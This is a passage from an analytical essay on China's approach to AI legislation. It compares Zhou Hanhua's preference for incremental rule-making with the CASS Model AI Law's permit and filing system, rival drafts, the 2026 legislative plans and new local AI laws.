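China has some experience of turning trials into wider rules. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines self-driving vehicles and financial AI, where regulators moved from local experiments to national standards and managed the risks through data protection and public safety measures. Local legislation can serve the same purpose, and *AI立法地方探路* (*Liaowang* magazine, 2026) describes local AI laws as a way to prepare for later national rules on AI safety.

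A sandbox gives its participants clearer terms for a limited period. It does less for companies outside it, which still face the ordinary rules, and local trials may widen the regional differences that Liu warns about. Liu also sees a risk that regulators who work closely with companies will come to serve those companies' interests, and proposes that an independent body evaluate the results. Some harms are also hard to reproduce in a trial. A test with a few hundred volunteers may show that a companion chatbot gives dangerous advice, but it is less likely to reveal the effects of millions of people talking to one every night for a year.

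## Does the Model AI Law fit Zhou's approach?

The Model AI Law comes from the academy where Zhou works and is meant to support the industry, as Zhou wants. But it would put the whole field under a single statute and require permits even for some research, and both are hard to reconcile with the small, quick steps Zhou favors. Later revisions eased some duties but kept the permits.

### Who wrote it?

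The draft's title page, in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), names no individual authors, only a CASS research group studying AI ethics review and regulation in China. Graham Webster identifies the group's leader as Zhou Hui in his introduction to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a collection of expert comments. Another contributor, the writer Johanna Costigan, calls Wang Jun one of the authors. The collection mentions Zhou Hanhua only in connection with privacy law. There is therefore no evidence that he helped write the Model AI Law, although without a full list of authors his involvement can't be ruled out.

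The group issued version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). In May 2024, Zhou Hui presented version 2.0 in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues on whether China needs an AI law. Zhou Hui's essay both describes version 2.0 and advises on what any AI law should contain, so it is not always clear which proposals are in the draft.

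### A National AI Office

Article 12 of version 1.0 makes a National AI Office responsible for both the development and the management of AI. Under Article 51, the office would write rules, organise technical standards, monitor risks, handle complaints and investigate violations. Version 2.0 would also have the regulator set up an expert committee on AI ethics.

An office with a duty to develop AI might be less inclined than an internet regulator to treat AI mainly as content, which would fit Zhou's approach. But version 1.0 does not specify where in the government the office would be, and the State Council could presumably place it inside the CAC.

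The draft Model AI Law also keeps much the same content rules as the Interim Measures. Under Article 14, anyone who develops, provides or uses AI must uphold socialist core values and may not generate prohibited content. But the draft lacks the Interim Measures' exemption for AI that isn't offered to the public, so Article 14 would cover even a hospital model used only by staff. On this point, the draft goes further than the existing rules in the direction Zhou objects to.

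Mingli Shi, a contributor to DigiChina's collection, says the office is meant to remedy "nine dragons governing water" (九龙治水), a Chinese expression for several agencies claiming authority over the same matter. Shi recalls that a similar concern arose while China was drafting its privacy law, when scholars such as Zhou Hanhua called for a new agency devoted to personal data. The Personal Information Protection Law instead gave the CAC a coordinating role, and the market regulator, the industry ministry and the police ministry kept their own powers. Shi expects the same to happen with AI unless the law gives the new office concrete powers to investigate and enforce, and limits the powers of existing agencies.

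Shi compares two responses to fragmented supervision, but does not say that Zhou supports an AI regulator, and made the comparison a year before Zhou's article on AI legislation appeared. A privacy regulator enforces one body of rules against everyone who handles personal data, whereas an AI regulator would share many of its cases with the authorities for medicine, transport or finance. Qiheng Chen, another contributor, thinks nobody can define such a regulator's scope without first identifying the harms from AI that existing laws cannot address. Zhou wants to revise the existing branches of law, and could consistently favour a separate agency for privacy but not for AI. The abstract of Zhou's 2024 article mentions neither kind of regulator.

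### Permits and filing

The draft Model AI Law's main regulatory tool is a "negative list" (负面清单) of AI products and services that need a government permit. Everything outside the list needs only a filing (Article 23). The National AI Office would draw up the list, considering how important a product is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, altered or misused it. The office would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73).

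A company would need the permit before starting research on a listed product and before offering it to customers (Article 24). Only organisations established in China and headed by a Chinese citizen could apply, and they would have to show that they had specialist staff, ethics review, emergency plans and enough money (Article 25). The office would normally decide within 45 days of accepting an application, but could extend this by ten days (Article 27). Working without a permit could cost a company up to 4 per cent of its previous year's revenue (Article 63).

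Article 29 fits Zhou's approach worst. It requires a new application whenever a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the product's risks. Zhou wants the state to legislate in small, quick steps, but Article 29 would slow down companies that improve their products in small, quick steps. A developer that updated a listed model every three months could spend more than half its time waiting for decisions. A refusal at the research stage might also do the kind of lasting damage that Zhou fears.

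The negative list is flexible in another way, because the office could add or remove products without waiting for the legislature to amend the statute. It also treats different kinds of AI differently, so calling the permit system "one-size-fits-all" would be unfair. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organisation behind the English translation, finds the draft's approach flexible and pragmatic, but thinks the balance between innovation and safety will depend on what goes on the list. Shi warns that a long or vague list could still hold the technology back.

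The filing rules in version 1.0 are closer to what Zhou Hanhua fears. Every provider outside the negative list would have to file within ten working days of launching a product or service (Article 44). "Provider" covers anyone who supplies AI commercially or offers it to the public for free (Article 71). The rules have no public-opinion test, so a company selling software that predicts how many spare parts a warehouse needs would have to file, just as the operator of a public chatbot would.

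In the 2024 symposium, Zhou Hui proposes requiring filing only from providers above a certain number of users, and exempting smaller ones and those that only do research outside the negative list. This would remove much of the conflict over filing. Zhou Hui defends the negative list as predictable, arguing that if the law sorted AI into risk grades without clear standards, companies could not plan and their compliance costs would rise. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that flexible regulation leaves companies unsure what the rules require, provided the entries on the list are precise.

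### Duties on foundation models

Foundation models are large models that other companies can adapt for many purposes. Version 1.0 does not define them, but Article 43 gives their developers special duties. These developers must manage risks and data, set fair terms for companies that build on the model, and stop serving those that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent body, made up mostly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish a social responsibility report each year.

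Chen regards this as progress, because the Interim Measures group the developer of a model with the company that sells an application based on it. Under the Model AI Law, the developer would have to help the seller explain the model and assess its risks, and could not use a contract or a claim of business secrecy to avoid this duty.

These duties fit Zhou Hanhua's view of AI as a technology better than the content rules do, because most of them depend on the developer's place in the supply chain and have little to do with publishing. But they may still be heavy, since Article 43 has no threshold for a model's size or capability. A university team that released a small model for free might need its own supervisory body. Developers of open-source models, which anyone may download and change, may not be able to afford continuing compliance, and Chen criticised version 1.0 for treating these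 models like any others. Zhou Hui's essay responds to this problem with special compliance guidance and, under certain conditions, reduced or no liability for people who offer open-source AI for free.

### Support for the industry

Zhou Hanhua would probably like Articles 15 to 22 most. They cover computing power, public data, training for specialists, investment and the use of AI by government. Many of them only "encourage" or "support", like the promises in the Interim Measures, but Article 16 is firmer and commits the state to issuing measures for supplying public computing power. Other chapters require the regulator to list minor violations that carry no penalty (Article 55) and to run a regulatory sandbox with reduced liability (Article 56).

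Version 2.0 adds tax credits for developers and providers that invest in AI safety. This resembles the incentive compatibility that Zhou Hanhua recommended for data protection, because companies would gain by taking precautions. Zhou Hui also suggests copyright exceptions for training data and special AI zones whose host cities would have more freedom over regulation. The zones could let the government try a rule in one city before extending it, although Zhou Hui does not present them as a substitute for a national statute.

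The draft does much less to remove obstructive rules. Zhou Hui writes that legislation should clear obstacles to development, which is close to Zhou Hanhua's demand, but version 1.0 repeals no existing rules. It refers to other state regulations for labels, security assessments and ethics review (Articles 35, 39 and 40). Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, warned in DigiChina's collection that the draft's filings and assessments might overlap with those already required. A chatbot company could have to file its algorithm with the CAC and its product with the National AI Office.

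### Do Chinese scholars want a single law?

Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law wants a different single statute. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (Zhang Linghan, 2024), Zhang calls for a law meant to promote development, written as general principles and completed step by step. Zhang is also the first-named author of a rival proposal from scholars at seven universities, which appeared in English as Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*.

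The rival draft reserves its strictest duties for "critical AI" (关键人工智能). This category covers AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Scientific research and free open-source AI would be exempt. Wang and colleagues call this system flexible and tiered, and contrast it with the "centralized, precautionary framework" of the Model AI Law. The quoted description fits the Model AI Law's permits better than its support for industry.

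In the 2024 symposium, Zhang Linghan argues that regulators should adjust the categories as the technology changes, to avoid "one-size-fits-all" regulation and achieve agile governance. Zhou Hanhua gives the danger of such regulation as a reason for legislating in small steps. If they disagree, it may be about how much a statute should settle at the start. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also prefers a law with few details, one that leaves matters such as road tests for self-driving cars and liability for medical AI to separate legislation for those industries.

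Mei Xiaying's reasons for thinking it is too early for a unified law are more theoretical. Mei argues that law can respond to new technology only late and to a limited extent, while a unified statute for a new field should be original and systematic. Mei would base the statute on two concepts, deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines. But Mei thinks transparency, accountability and explainability will not form a coherent theory until researchers can explain how these algorithms reach their results. Zhou's more practical objection is that a broad law could harm the industry even if its theory were sound.

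Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS comes closest to Zhou's method. Zhi told Chen Lei that China should keep making rules field by field and pass one AI law when conditions are ripe. Lawmakers would first need to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules work. Court cases and local experiments could supply some of this knowledge. But a legislature can nearly always claim to need more knowledge, so Zhi's sequence could postpone the general law indefinitely.

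Zhou's abstract leaves open whether a general statute should follow the small steps. The views of Zhou's colleagues cannot settle the question either, because Wang Yi, from the same institute as Zhi, wants a dedicated AI law.

### Where legislation stands in late 2026

The government has been considering a national AI law since 2023, when the State Council planned to submit a draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The commitment was still cautious in March 2026, when the Standing Committee's work report promised to strengthen research on AI legislation (环球时报 [*Global Times*], 2026).

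The State Council and the Standing Committee released their 2026 legislative plans on 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). The State Council's plan calls for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), it also calls for faster lawmaking on data, computing power, algorithms, cybersecurity, supply chains and important uses of AI. The Standing Committee (全国人大常委会, 2026) had revised its plan on 20 April. In the passage that Chen quotes, the committee asks the responsible bodies to research and draft AI legislation, with the timing of any review depending on circumstances.

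The 2023 plan referred to a "draft AI law" (人工智能法草案), while the 2026 plans use broader wording that could mean one statute or several. The State Council appears to be preparing general legislation while speeding up narrower rules. Zhou would presumably welcome the narrower rules if they treated AI as a technology, but "comprehensive legislation" could take a form Zhou would accept or one Zhou warns against.

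Officials already use much of Zhou's vocabulary. Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026) reports on a press conference where Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng praised small, quick and targeted lawmaking, and described making, amending, repealing and interpreting rules as a combined effort. The government had reviewed more than 600 administrative regulations, and seven packages of changes had amended 58 laws and regulations and repealed 28. Wu did not present this as a clean-up of AI rules, and the review did not cover departmental rules such as the Interim Measures. Wu also promised faster research on comprehensive AI legislation, so the ministry evidently sees no contradiction between such legislation and small, targeted changes.

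MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) likewise reports continuity with earlier policy in an article by Wang Hongyu, an official at the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, no official draft of a comprehensive law has appeared, although the national legislature's plans for 2025 and 2026 included AI legislation. China still had no such law in October 2026, when *Liaowang* surveyed local legislation.

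Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local laws to promote the AI industry in 2022, and many more places followed with drafts in 2026. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen began reviewing theirs, and Guangzhou's was about to go to its third reading. Guangdong province and Hangzhou sought public comment on theirs between July and September. Wang and colleagues found that earlier local rules mostly repeated existing provisions and promoted regional industry, but the new drafts contain more regulation. Jiangsu's would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's interests in fields such as health care and finance, and Hangzhou's seeks to prevent companies from using AI as a pretext for malicious lay-offs.

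These laws are small steps only in the territory they apply to, since a single local law may cover computing power, data, investment, ethics and safety. They treat AI mainly as an industry to develop, as Zhou recommends, but the drafts in Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou also require providers of generative AI to prevent illegal content. Promised support can also fall short. When Shenzhen's legislature checked how the city's law was working, it found that officials had sometimes published lists of possible uses for AI without doing enough to put them into practice. Experts and local lawmakers told *Liaowang* that national legislation would have to settle larger questions, such as who is liable when AI injures someone.
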